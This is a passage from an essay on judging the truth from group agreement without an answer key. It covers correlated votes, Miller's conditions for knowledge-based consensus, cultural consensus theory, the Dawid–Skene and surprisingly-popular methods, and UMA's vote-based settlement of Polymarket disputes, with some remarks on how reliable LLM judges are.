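Nine votes with *r* = 0.4 count as 9/4.2, or about two, independent votes. Ninety count as about 2.5, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/*r*, which is 2.5. In the misleading-evidence example, *r* is only about 0.06, but even a million jurors count as no more than 16. Fifteen independent jurors who were each right 66% of the time would reach a correct majority in about 90% of trials, which is also the most the million jurors could achieve.

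The formula has limits. Some patterns of dependence don't show up in the correlations between pairs, so two groups with the same *r* can have different chances of a correct majority. When competence is below one half, a higher effective number makes a correct majority less likely. And we can't infer *r* from agreement alone, because voters who always agree may be copying each other's mistakes or may make none.

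### When agreement is good evidence

Crowds can be very accurate. In 1907 the English scientist Francis Galton reported on a competition at a livestock fair to guess the weight of an ox. The median guess, the middle one when all the guesses are put in order, was very close to the true weight. If people's estimates are independent and have no systematic bias, errors in opposite directions cancel, and the average approaches the truth as the number of estimates grows. But if an unusually thick coat had made the ox look heavier to everyone, more guesses wouldn't have corrected the error. Galton could check the crowd's accuracy because the ox was weighed, so his result is a good reason to trust similar crowds to estimate the weight of cattle.

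For many scientific questions, an outsider has no direct way to check the answer. The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that an outsider may still conclude that a claim is true because scientists agree on it, provided that shared knowledge is the best explanation for their agreement. Similarly, if I hear squeaking in the kitchen, find chewed cheese in the cupboard and see a hole beneath it, I can reasonably infer that there is a mouse without seeing it. We can infer shared knowledge from a consensus in the same way, but first we have to rule out the other explanations for the agreement.

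Scientists might agree by luck, because they share a bias or misleading evidence, or for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1956 leading American geneticists issued a consensus report on atomic radiation that concealed serious disagreements about safe doses. They hid these because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and because they thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty. The number of geneticists who signed the report was therefore very weak evidence about which doses were safe.

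Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, had already proposed shared knowledge as one of several possible explanations for a consensus. On Tucker's account, it is the best explanation when the group is large, nobody has coerced its members, and they share nothing else that could explain their agreement. Miller objects that different biases can lead to the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive there, and drug companies sold patented antacids that patients had to keep taking. These influences were largely unrelated, but all favoured the acid theory. In 1984 Barry Marshall tried to overturn the consensus by infecting himself with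 the bacteria and curing himself with antibiotics. He and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Miller replaces Tucker's conditions with three others. First, the scientists must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms. At a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, delegates agreed on a document that used phrases such as "women's empowerment" and "family planning", but they could each interpret these phrases differently, so they hadn't necessarily agreed on much. Second, several different kinds of evidence must appear to support the conclusion, with nobody ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.

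The third is that the people who agree must be socially diverse. Imagine that scientists agree that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Surveys of patients find no link, and chemists find that smoke becomes less harmful in open air. Then you discover that tobacco companies helped pay for all the studies. The studies still seem to support each other, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. You would want to hear from researchers without tobacco money, and from non-smokers as well as smokers. Diversity also protects against influences nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a medical trial.

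This is probably the best case for relying on consensus when we can't check the answer ourselves. An outsider who can't judge a study of lung tissue may still be able to find out who paid for it and whether other laboratories used different methods. The consensus doesn't have to be unanimous. Miller notes that if each of 100 people has a 95% chance of believing something, they will almost never all believe it, but more than 90 of them usually will. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that a consensus is right, and checking them requires knowing a good deal about how people reached it. We would learn almost nothing about whether the conditions hold by getting twenty-five identical answers from one language model.

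### Whether a follower's vote adds anything

People usually learn from others, so it isn't obvious whether to count their votes separately. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that a guru's blind followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. On Miller's account of this argument, someone's agreement is evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, and a blind follower agrees in both cases. Thomas Kelly similarly holds that the number of people who agree means little unless they reached their views independently. Jennifer Lackey objects that most followers aren't blind. In her view, they may have good reasons for trusting their source and would stop if it seemed unreliable, so their agreement can still count as evidence.

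If a follower accepts 90% of the guru's true claims but only 50% of the false ones, she is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to agree with a claim when it is true, so her agreement is some evidence for it. An independent judge who is right 80% of the time on both true and false claims provides stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A blind follower accepts true and false claims alike, so her ratio is 1 and her agreement is no evidence. If a second critical follower catches the same false claims as the first, her agreement adds nothing. Goldman is therefore right about blind followers and Lackey about critical ones. To find out which kind we have, we would need to see how they respond to claims we already know to be false.

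Miller thinks the value of agreement depends on how differently people reached the answer, and that causal independence is the wrong thing to ask for. Scientists who divide up the work and rely on each other's results often do better than people working alone, and discussion can make everyone more competent by giving them evidence they lacked. But people who have never met may all use the same faulty method, and then their agreement is worth no more than one person's opinion.

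In *Beyond Numbers*, Boyer-Kassem lists Goldman, Kelly and Lackey among the many philosophers who accept that more believers make a stronger case, other things being equal. Boyer-Kassem argues that they are wrong to count believers at all. Suppose three scientists grade two hypotheses. Alice rates A fair and B good, Bob rates A poor and B fair, and Carmen rates A excellent and B poor. B wins the vote by two to one, but A has the better set of grades: excellent, fair and poor, against good, fair and poor for B. Boyer-Kassem proposes that people grade every answer and then compare the grades, which preserves information that a vote discards. But if all three scientists had read the same misleading study, their grades would be misleading too.

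## Estimating the key from the pattern of agreement

A vote count also ignores who agrees with whom. Suppose a teacher has lost the answers to a true-or-false test. Ana and Ben gave the same answer to almost every question, while Carl agreed with each of them about half the time, as he would by tossing a coin. If the three worked separately, the most likely explanation is that Ana and Ben know the subject and Carl was guessing. The teacher can then use Ana's and Ben's answers to mark the test without looking anything up.

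Anthropologists often face a similar problem. A visitor who asks people in a community how they classify diseases will get conflicting answers and can't tell who knows best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced a method that uses only people's answers to estimate both how much each person knows and which answers are right. It is probably the strongest case for deriving a key from answers alone.

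### From matching answers to competence

The method, known as cultural consensus theory, assumes that each question has one correct answer for everybody. It also assumes that people's answers are independent given the truth, as in the usual version of Condorcet's theorem, and that the questions are equally difficult, so that a person has the same competence on all of them.

Competence here is the probability *D* that a person knows the answer. Anyone who doesn't know it guesses, and is equally likely to pick any of the *L* options. On a true-or-false test, someone with a competence of 0.6 therefore gets about 80% of the questions right, because they know 60% of the answers and guess half of the other 40% correctly.

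Take two people with competences D₁ and D₂. The probability that both know the answer is D₁D₂, and in that case they are certain to match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches whatever the other person answered with probability 1/L. The probability *m* that their answers match is therefore

m = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L,

which rearranges to

D₁D₂ = (Lm − 1)/(L − 1).

On a true-or-false test, the right-hand side is 2m − 1. We can count how often two people's answers match without knowing which answers are right, so we can estimate the product of their competences without a key.

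One pair isn't enough, because a product of 0.35 could come from 0.5 and 0.7, or from 0.35 and 1. But three people form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. In a test that Romney and colleagues ran with 40 true-or-false questions, one student, whom we can call A, matched B on 27 questions and C on 25, while B and C matched on 34. The match rates are 0.675, 0.625 and 0.85, so

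AB = 0.35, AC = 0.25 and BC = 0.70.

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives A² = 0.125, so A is about 0.35. Then B is about 0.99 and C about 0.71. The researchers also had the real key, which gave competences of 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80. The estimate for A was very close, but B was too high and C too low, as can easily happen with only 40 questions. Adding more people helps, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people. With all 41 students who took the test, a computer search for the competences that best fitted the 820 pairs gave 0.33, 0.78 and 0.74 for these three.

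The last step is to weight each answer by the person's competence. On a true-or-false question, a person with a competence of 0.8 is right 90% of the time, so their answer is nine times as likely to be right as wrong. For a person with a competence of 0.2, who is right 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5. Ratios from independent people multiply, and 1.5⁵ is about 7.6, so one person with a competence of 0.8 outweighs five with a competence of 0.2 who all disagree with them, even though a simple majority vote would favor the five.

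### The students and the film star

The 41 students were selected at random from people relaxing in the student union at the University of California, Irvine. They judged general-knowledge statements, such as that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. Competence estimated from the matches correlated 0.93 with competence scored from the actual answer key, although the average estimate was slightly too high, at 0.54 instead of 0.49. The derived key was right on 39 of the 40 questions.

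The exception was a statement that an actor called Burton starred in *Spartacus*. The star was Kirk Douglas, but most of the students marked the statement true, and it was also true in the derived key. The method also gives a probability for each answer, but these were so close to 0 or 1 that Romney and colleagues found them uninteresting, and they would not have helped anyone spot the *Spartacus* error.

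The researchers then tried the method on two students who knew a lot and two who knew little. It got 37 of the 40 answers right. For 28 questions, the calculated probability of the chosen answer was at least 99%, and all 28 answers were correct. All three mistakes were on questions where the students split two against two. But the researchers had picked these students based on their competence, which they could not have done with only four people to ask.

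Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, divided the students into ten random groups of four instead. In eight groups, the pattern of matches fitted the model well. In one of the other two, two reasonable ways of fitting the model gave different answers to nine of the 40 questions.

The two measures of competence also had a correlation of 0.98 in a history of psychology exam with 60 students and five options per question, and 0.89 in an exam on the psychology of humour with 35 students. Batchelder and Romney then simulated groups of ten people answering 50 questions. On average, the estimated competences came within 0.02 of the true ones, and they varied only slightly more than estimates made with the key would have. The simulated people were built to satisfy the method's assumptions, so this result shows how well the method works when those assumptions are true.

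If the assumptions hold, the method needs few people. With an average competence of 0.7, nine people are enough to settle at least 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence. According to Batchelder and Romney, weighted answers and a simple majority mostly agree in large groups. The method is therefore most useful for small groups whose members differ a lot in competence, and for identifying the competent members.

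### Doctors who make different kinds of mistake

The statisticians Dawid and Skene (1979) had already developed a similar method for medical records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It estimates how often each observer makes mistakes about patients when nobody has the true answers. Their model gives each observer a table of error rates instead of a single competence. The table lists how likely the observer is to give each rating for each true condition.

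To fit the model, we start with a provisional key, such as the majority answers, and use it to estimate each observer's error rates. We then use those error rates to calculate how probable each possible answer is, which gives a better provisional key, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing. This checks the observers only against each other. Because they are separate and can disagree, we can detect that one of them is unreliable, but not that they are all unreliable in the same way.

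Error tables can recover the right answers in some cases where voting fails badly. In the earlier example of 101 doctors, the majority misses almost every patient with a rare disease. But about 30 of the doctors will call a sick patient sick, while only about one will call a healthy patient sick. If their mistakes are independent, the patients fall into two clearly separate groups, which the model can find without anyone knowing who is sick. To label the groups correctly, we only need to assume that doctors say "sick" more often about sick patients than about healthy ones, even if they are wrong about most sick patients.

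Some software builds in this assumption. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) present a program for fitting the Dawid–Skene model and several variants, with examples in which anaesthetists rate patients and dentists rate teeth. By default, the program treats each rater roughly as if eight earlier ratings had suggested that they are right 60% of the time. Pullin and colleagues describe this as a weakly held belief that raters do better than a coin flip. The programmers chose this starting belief without drawing it from the ratings, though the ratings can outweigh it.

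### The reversed key

The three equations for students A, B and C have a second solution, −0.35, −0.99 and −0.71, because changing the sign of both numbers in a product leaves the product the same. A negative competence means doing worse than chance, and someone at −0.99 would get almost every question wrong. If we reverse every answer in the key and change the sign of everybody's competence, the model predicts the same table of answers.

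Batchelder and Romney prove this for a more general model of yes-or-no questions, in which people may also tend to say "yes". The answers determine the key only "up to a complete reversal". They suggest choosing the version in which most people do better than chance. The original method avoids the problem by not allowing negative competence. Either way, the researcher has to assume that people are more often right than wrong, as Condorcet did.

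This gap is small. Forty true-or-false questions have about a trillion possible keys, and with enough data that meet the assumptions, the method can reduce them to two, a key and its reverse. Anyone who knows that students can usually name the capital of Hungary can then choose between them. For general knowledge, exams and local customs, few people would defend the reversed key.

The possibility that models judge answers no better than chance is harder to dismiss on difficult questions. Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven language models to judge whether proposed answers to reasoning questions were correct, and compared the verdicts with human labels. On the harder of two sets of questions, all seven accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones when they had no reference answer, which is the situation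 in which someone would want to derive a key. A statistical model that assumed the judges accepted right answers more often then ranked the answers the wrong way round. The sample contained only about 24 correct answers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

With five options instead of two, a complete reversal is impossible if people who don't know the answer guess evenly, because two people who were always wrong would match on only a quarter of the questions. But real mistakes often aren't spread evenly. If everyone has learned from the same faulty textbook, they will match on its errors, and the method will count those matches as knowledge. Romney and colleagues acknowledge that their method copes badly with people who "know" wrong answers. They also advise against putting much faith in the derived answer to any particular question, a risk *Spartacus* illustrates well, because nobody can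 prove that the question belongs with the others and is about as difficult.

### When no shared answer exists

The method checks whether people are drawing on one body of knowledge by breaking the table of corrected match rates into underlying factors and calculating how much of the agreement each one explains. If the answers reflect a single key, the first factor should be several times larger than the second, and nobody should have a clearly negative competence. For the 41 students, the first factor was about five times as large as the second.

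Weller had also asked people in a Guatemalan town about 27 diseases. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, their answers passed the check easily. The first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, and the average competence was 0.82. But when 23 people divided the diseases into those that need hot remedies and those that need cold ones, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first factor. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people did not share a system of hot and cold remedies, though many writers had assumed that people in Latin America do.

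This is an advantage over voting. Because 23 is odd, a majority vote would have produced an answer for every disease, and the list of winning answers would not have shown that there was no shared belief behind them.

### Copying looks like competence

People can pass the check without being right, or even without having reached their answers separately. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), one language model played four people from each of 20 countries and chose sides in 310 scenarios per country. The researchers followed a common rule in this field and took a first factor more than three times the size of the second as evidence of a shared culture. All 20 groups passed, typically with a ratio of about 23, and any two personas agreed about 95% of the time. The check was suitable for the researchers' purpose, which was to confirm that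 the personas weren't unrelated caricatures. But each group's four sets of answers came from the same model, so their agreement is poor evidence that any of them is correct.

Copying can badly mislead the method. Suppose one student answers a true-or-false test by tossing a coin, two others copy all her answers, and two more work alone, each with a competence of 0.8. The three who share answers always match, so the product for each pair of them is 1. The product is 0.64 for the two good students, and about 0 for a good student paired with any of the three. The best fit gives these three a competence of 1 and the good students a competence of 0, so the derived key matches the coin tosses.

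We could test for independence directly only if we had the key, because the test requires scoring each answer as right or wrong. Romney and colleagues point out that if their model is correct, people's answers will be correlated, but these scores will not be. In the example, the three students who share answers would all be wrong on the same questions, so their scores would be correlated.

Shared mistakes can occur without cheating. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why medical tests make the same mistakes. They may measure the same biological marker, or they may all work better on severe cases. Ideally, a researcher would use knowledge of how the tests work, which the results don't contain, to decide which tests to treat as linked.

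Repeated answers from one language model are an extreme case of dependent votes. Zhang and Martinez collected ten verdicts per item from each of their seven models under several conditions. On the easier set of questions, the effective number of votes was between 1.07 and 1.81, so ten verdicts were worth less than two independent ones. They then fitted a statistical model in the tradition of Dawid and Skene that treated the ten verdicts as independent. This model counts the same wrong verdict given ten times as agreement among ten competent judges, and it underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and question set.

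Zhang and Martinez improved the estimates by adding a parameter for the correlation between verdicts, but the estimates can still be far too low. In one simulation, the false acceptance and false rejection rates added up to 0.25, and the correlation between verdicts was 0.9. With ten verdicts per item, the estimated total averaged about 0.03 when verdicts were assumed to be independent and about 0.06 with the correlation parameter. More verdicts from the same judge model hardly help, but a sample of items with true labels can, because it provides information that doesn't come from the judges.

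### What a culture holds to be correct

Romney and colleagues designed their method to find out what a group of people believes or knows, and its assumptions are much easier to defend for that purpose. *The relevance of traditional knowledge systems for ethnopharmacological research* describes the correct answer in cultural consensus theory as the one most people give. *The Interval Consensus Model* mentions the probability that people associate with the word "seldom". If people all agreed on this, they could hardly all be wrong, as with the meaning of *pluie*.

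Individuals can still be wrong about their own culture, and the method is good at identifying who knows more. The anthropologist James Boster led members of the Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name the varieties of manioc. Women agreed with one another more than men did, and Boster concluded that they knew more about manioc. The people who agreed most with the group also repeated their own answers most consistently when he asked again. This consistency suggests that they had learned the names properly, although someone who had firmly learned a wrong name would also repeat it.

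Problems start when we treat the culturally correct answer as the factually correct one. All 24 people in the Guatemalan town said that gastritis was not contagious, and the method gave each of its classifications a probability above 99.99%. That is strong evidence of what people in the town believed. But doctors now know that a common cause of gastritis is the bacterium Barry Marshall infected himself with, which can spread from one person to another. More interviews in the town would have made the survey more precise, but they would not have helped anyone discover this.

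The same distinction matters now that researchers are applying the method to language models. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) defines a respondent's cultural competence as the degree to which their answers match the group consensus. A model that scores high on this measure tends to give the same answers as people in the group. We can't tell from the score whether to follow the model's medical advice.

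### What disagreement can prove

We can drop nearly all of these assumptions, but then we can no longer estimate the key. Corrada-Emmanuel asks which scores are logically possible, given how respondents agree and disagree. Suppose two judges mark the same ten answers as right or wrong and disagree about four of them. One judge must be mistaken on each of those four, so they have made at least four mistakes between them and can't both have marked nine or more answers correctly. If we require judges to be right at least 90% of the time, this proves that at least one of them falls short, even if we don't know any of the answers.

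The proof requires only that each question have a correct answer. The judges don't need to be independent or better than chance, and the questions don't need to be equally difficult. But the proof doesn't show which of the disputed marks are right, and it would not have worked if the judges had agreed about all ten.

Corrada-Emmanuel seems to claim too much for this kind of reasoning in the paper's main illustration. A panel of people and GPT-4 each compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies. The panel preferred the first reply five times and the second ten times, and called ten pairs a tie. GPT-4 preferred the first reply four times and the second 18 times, and called three pairs a tie. According to Corrada-Emmanuel, these totals prove that the two graders can't both have been right more than 46% of the time on every kind of pair. But if the true key has six pairs in which the first reply is better,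 15 in which the second is better, and four ties, the panel could have judged five, ten and four of these correctly, and GPT-4 four, 15 and three. Both would then have been right at least two-thirds of the time on every kind of pair. This counterexample undermines the claim about these two graders, but not the general method.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, also suggests treating a proposed answer key as one more respondent. If two judges agree with each other but not with the key, someone must be wrong, but it could be the judges or whoever wrote the key.

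## Using people's predictions of other people's answers

Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania usually also knows that many people think it is Philadelphia. A vote ignores this second fact. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use it by asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. This rule works on a single question, while cultural consensus theory needs many questions to estimate who is competent.

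### Philadelphia and Columbia

Suppose 60% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If it were the capital, more people would say so, perhaps 90%. Prelec and colleagues assume that people know both percentages, but not which one applies. Someone who is certain that Philadelphia is the capital will predict 90% "yes" votes, someone who is certain that it isn't will predict 60%, and everyone else will predict something in between. The average prediction is therefore above 60%. "Yes" gets fewer votes than people predicted and "no" gets more, so the rule picks "no", even though most people voted "yes".

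The same argument works for any question with two possible answers. Each person's prediction of the support for the right answer is a weighted average of the share of people who choose it and the share who would choose it if it were wrong. As long as the first share is larger, no prediction can exceed it, so people will on average underestimate the support for the right answer. The people who are right can therefore be a small minority, provided there are more of them than there would be if their answer were wrong, whereas Condorcet's theorem requires voters who are right more than half the time.

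The rule would even help the 101 doctors whose majority misses almost every case of a rare disease. If they know how rare the disease is and how often their colleagues spot it, they will predict, on average, that about 3% of their colleagues will call a sick patient "sick", far below the 30% who do. The rule is less reliable for healthy patients. On average, about one of the 101 doctors calls a healthy patient sick, slightly fewer than the doctors predict. But by chance, two or more will do so for about 27% of healthy patients, and the rule will then wrongly pick "sick". Prelec and colleagues prove their theorem for an unlimited crowd, where such chance variation doesn't occur.

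Giving more weight to the answers of people who say they are more confident can't always work. Prelec and colleagues show this using simplified versions of two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote "yes" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of "yes" voters in their answer | 2/3 | 2/3 |
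| Confidence of "no" voters in their answer | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Share of "yes" votes that "yes" voters predict | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| Share of "yes" votes that "no" voters predict | 5/7 | 1/4 |
| Average prediction of "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | no | yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidences but opposite right answers. Any rule that uses only votes and confidences must give both questions the same answer, so it will get one of them wrong.

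The difference comes from what people believe before they consult their own memories, which statisticians call a prior. Everyone knows that Philadelphia is a large and famous city, so they start with a 7/12 chance that it is the capital. If it were, 20/21 of people would vote "yes", and if not, 2/3 would. For a "yes" voter, the weights of the two possibilities are 7/12 × 20/21 = 5/9 and 5/12 × 2/3 = 5/18. The first is twice the second, so her confidence is 2/3. For Columbia, people start with only a 1/3 chance, and 2/3 of them would vote "yes" if it were the capital and 1/6 if it weren't. The weights are 2/9 and 1/9, so a "yes" voter's confidence is again 2/3. But she expects far fewer people to agree with her than she would on the Philadelphia question, and the surprisingly popular rule uses that difference.

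Prelec and colleagues also prove a general version. For any pattern of votes and confidences, and whichever answer is correct, some set of prior beliefs would produce that pattern. This holds even with an unlimited number of people who reason perfectly.

The surprisingly popular rule is a serious challenge to the claim that nobody can derive a key from responses alone, because it can overrule a wrong majority without using known answers or track records. However, it requires people's predictions as well as their answers. It is also guaranteed to work only if people's votes and predictions come from the kind of reasoning in the model, and the responses to one question can't establish that they do.

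### Capitals, skin lesions and paintings

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items for which they knew the right answers. Three groups of people at MIT and Princeton judged whether the largest city in each of the 50 states was its capital. Online workers judged 80 general-knowledge statements, and 25 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in 80 photographs were malignant, which biopsies had already determined. Art professionals and MIT students estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks.

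Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, but those questions suited it because each had a famous city as a tempting wrong answer. It made only 14% fewer errors on general knowledge. For 81% of those statements, the workers predicted, on average, that between 40% and 60% of people would say "true". If everybody predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority answer, so predictions near 50% leave the rule little chance to change the result.

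Majorities went wrong in a different way on the art prices. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of judging it to be worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals had only a 10% chance. Each of them knew that expensive works are rare, so it was sensible to guess low about an unfamiliar one. But a vote counts this shared knowledge again for every voter. People's predictions reflect the same knowledge, so comparing votes with predictions largely cancels it out. In effect, the rule classed a work as expensive when about 25% of people did, which removed the bias towards low prices.

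### When nobody has the evidence

The most important assumption is that the respondents together have enough evidence to settle the question. If their evidence is misleading, the rule will pick the answer that best fits it, as a jury of unlimited size does in Dietrich and List's model. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking whether something is likely "given current evidence" rather than whether it is true. This makes the answer easier to defend but changes the question.

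The rule also cannot overturn a mistake unless at least one person dissents. If everyone gives the same answer, its share of the vote is 100%, and no prediction can be higher than that.

The dissenters can also be wrong. Suppose 3% of people say the Moon landings were faked, but on average people predicted that only 1% would say so. The rule would select "faked" as the correct answer. The theorem excludes this case because its ideal respondents form beliefs only in response to evidence, so a belief is always more common when it is true. Real people form beliefs for many other reasons.

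Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* corrects their study of the 2017 season and includes a game the rule got wrong. Only 22% of participants picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but the average prediction was that 20% would, so the rule picked the Browns, and the Steelers won. The study had first reported that the rule, applied to people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, correctly predicted 174 of 256 games. Fixing a coding error lowered the figure to 170, which was better than 69 of the 94 media experts in the comparison but slightly worse than the majority pick of those experts.

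*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered tests. Students predicted 216 football games, and the rule was right on 51.4% of them, against 53.9% for the majority. Among students who scored in the top fifth on a football quiz, the rule did slightly better than the majority (60.2% against 59.0%), a difference of two and a half games, with a tie counted as half. The rule also did slightly better on 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections (80.0% against 79.1%) and on 465 basketball games predicted mostly by fans and gamblers (67.3% against 65.9%). In all three tests, statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat every method of combining the participants' answers.

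Rutchick and colleagues conclude that the rule works best with people who know the subject. For elections, though, it mattered how they identified those people. Among participants who passed a knowledge test, which itself needs an answer key, the rule got 82.7% of races right. Among those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, it got 71.8%, worse than the majority's 77.3%.

The results should also be noisy even if the rule is sound. In simulations that met all of their assumptions, Prelec and colleagues found that an individual was right 75% of the time, a majority 86% of the time, and the rule almost always in a large crowd. But with 50 questions and 30 respondents, only about 40% of simulated studies found a statistically significant advantage over the majority, so a few disappointing football seasons don't refute the rule. I expect it to help less with games than with state capitals,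 because nobody knows the result of a game beforehand the way some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

Hosseini and colleagues extended the rule from single answers to rankings. They asked 720 online workers to compare four countries by population, four films by box-office takings or four paintings by price, and to predict how other workers would respond. When the task was to name the top item, the votes alone and the predictions alone were about as accurate as random guesses. Combining them gave much better results, and with full rankings the rule beat six standard voting methods while using a third as many responses. But the workers gave their predictions as rankings, which the researchers had to convert into percentages. They chose the two numbers used in the conversion by testing which worked best on 15 questions with known answers, so their version of the rule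 still depends on an answer key. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports that the original rule does worse than majority voting when the respondents are language models.

### Paying for honest answers

Someone who wants "no" to win can cheat by predicting that hardly anyone will choose it, which makes its actual support look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme Prelec published in 2004.

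The scheme pays people for accurate predictions, and also pays them for their answers according to

log(actual share of votes / predicted share of votes).

In the Philadelphia example, one third of people vote "no", but on average people predict that only about 19% will. A "no" voter therefore scores about 0.6 for her answer and a "yes" voter about −0.2.

A "yes" voter who expects other people to answer honestly does best to answer honestly too, because she doesn't know that Philadelphia isn't the capital. She thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it is. In that case "no" would get only 1/21 of the votes, far fewer than people predict, and would score about −1.1. Averaging over both possibilities, she expects a score just above zero for saying "yes" and below −0.5 for saying "no".

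The truth serum rewards sincerity, so it can't correct honest mistakes like those of the "yes" voters in this example. It can also reward honest answers about matters of taste, where no answer is correct. Its advantage is that nobody has to know the right answer to work out the payments. Hosseini and colleagues class it as a form of peer prediction, a family of methods for cases where researchers can't check what people report.

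Reciprocal scoring is a simpler scheme for forecasts that nobody can settle soon, such as the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into groups and reward each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If I expect the other group to work hard and reason well, my best guess about their median may be my own best estimate of the chance. But if I think the chance is 30% because of something they don't know, and I expect them to say 10%, I will earn more by writing 10%. Similarly, a scheme that rewards matching gives a person who knows the capital is Harrisburg a reason to say "Philadelphia", whereas the truth serum rewards her for saying "Harrisburg".

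### Settling bets by vote

Some gambling websites now use payment for matching to decide what happened in the world. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts on future events, and a "yes" contract pays out if the event happens, so somebody has to declare whether it did. On Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit. The outcome stands unless somebody objects in time, in which case the dispute can go to a vote among holders of digital tokens from a separate service called UMA. Voters who commit more tokens have more say in the result.

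According to UMA, a voter who votes incorrectly or misses a vote loses 0.1% of her committed tokens to those who voted accurately, and the majority determines which vote is correct. In an audit, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2022) said that the system moves tokens from minority and absent voters to majority voters.

Suppose a voter has committed 10,000 tokens, so she loses 10 if she votes with the minority. She is 90% sure that the right answer is "yes", but thinks there is an 80% chance that most votes will be for "no". Her average loss depends only on how she expects others to vote, so it is eight tokens if she votes "yes" and two if she votes "no".

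The scheme's defenders reasonably reply that if voters can't coordinate, the truth is usually the most obvious answer for them all to choose. Economists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point, and *SoK* (2025), a study of decentralised prediction markets, gives this as the reason the system often works. UMA also keeps votes secret until the voting ends. In *The Power of Blind Consensus*, the company argues that secrecy makes each voter rely on her own judgement. Secrecy makes it harder to copy other voters, but a voter can still guess what they will do, and the payments reward her for guessing well.

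In 2025, traders bet on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. On 24 June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket, a collared shirt and matching trousers, without a tie. Under the market's rules, a consensus of credible reporting would settle the question, and The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* reports that about a dozen news outlets called the outfit a suit. Traders who had bet on "no" objected that the jacket was more stylised than a normal suit jacket. They also had a precedent, since UMA had already decided that a similar outfit from May wasn't a suit, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*.

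The dispute went to three votes. In the first, 92.74% of the voting power supported "no suit yet", and in the second 93.76% did. In the third, after the deadline had passed, 93.25% supported "no suit". The market settled as "no" on 8 July, after traders had exchanged contracts worth $242 million. These figures all come from Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*.

Every voter could see the earlier ruling, and by the second vote they could see the result of the first vote too. A voter who only wanted to avoid the penalty would therefore have voted "no" without looking at a photograph. The second and third votes added little evidence about the outfit, even if everyone cast them in secret. The penalty is small, and some voters may have sincerely believed that an outfit like this isn't a suit, or that UMA ought to follow its own precedent. But we can't tell how many voted for those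 reasons and how many were just guessing the majority, so 93% agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. According to The Defiant, three accounts also supplied more than 70% of the voting power in the dispute.

As with *pluie*, a survey of speakers could have provided a fairly good answer key. Press reports were a rough substitute, and a vote weighted by holdings of a digital token is a much worse one.

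A clearer failure came in March 2025, in a market with about $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. The market settled as "yes" even though no qualifying agreement existed (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Oracle Is Not Enough*). *SoK* points out that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large token holders are visibly backing a wrong outcome. It also reports that five accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes at the time of its study.

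Voters may also have bets of their own. A Wall Street Journal investigation, published in Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over a year, at least one voter had money on the outcome. A large bet can be worth more than a 0.1% penalty. One voter who regularly bet on the disputes defended the practice by saying that people with no money at stake spent at most five minutes on research. UMA's spokesman said there was no credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost money.

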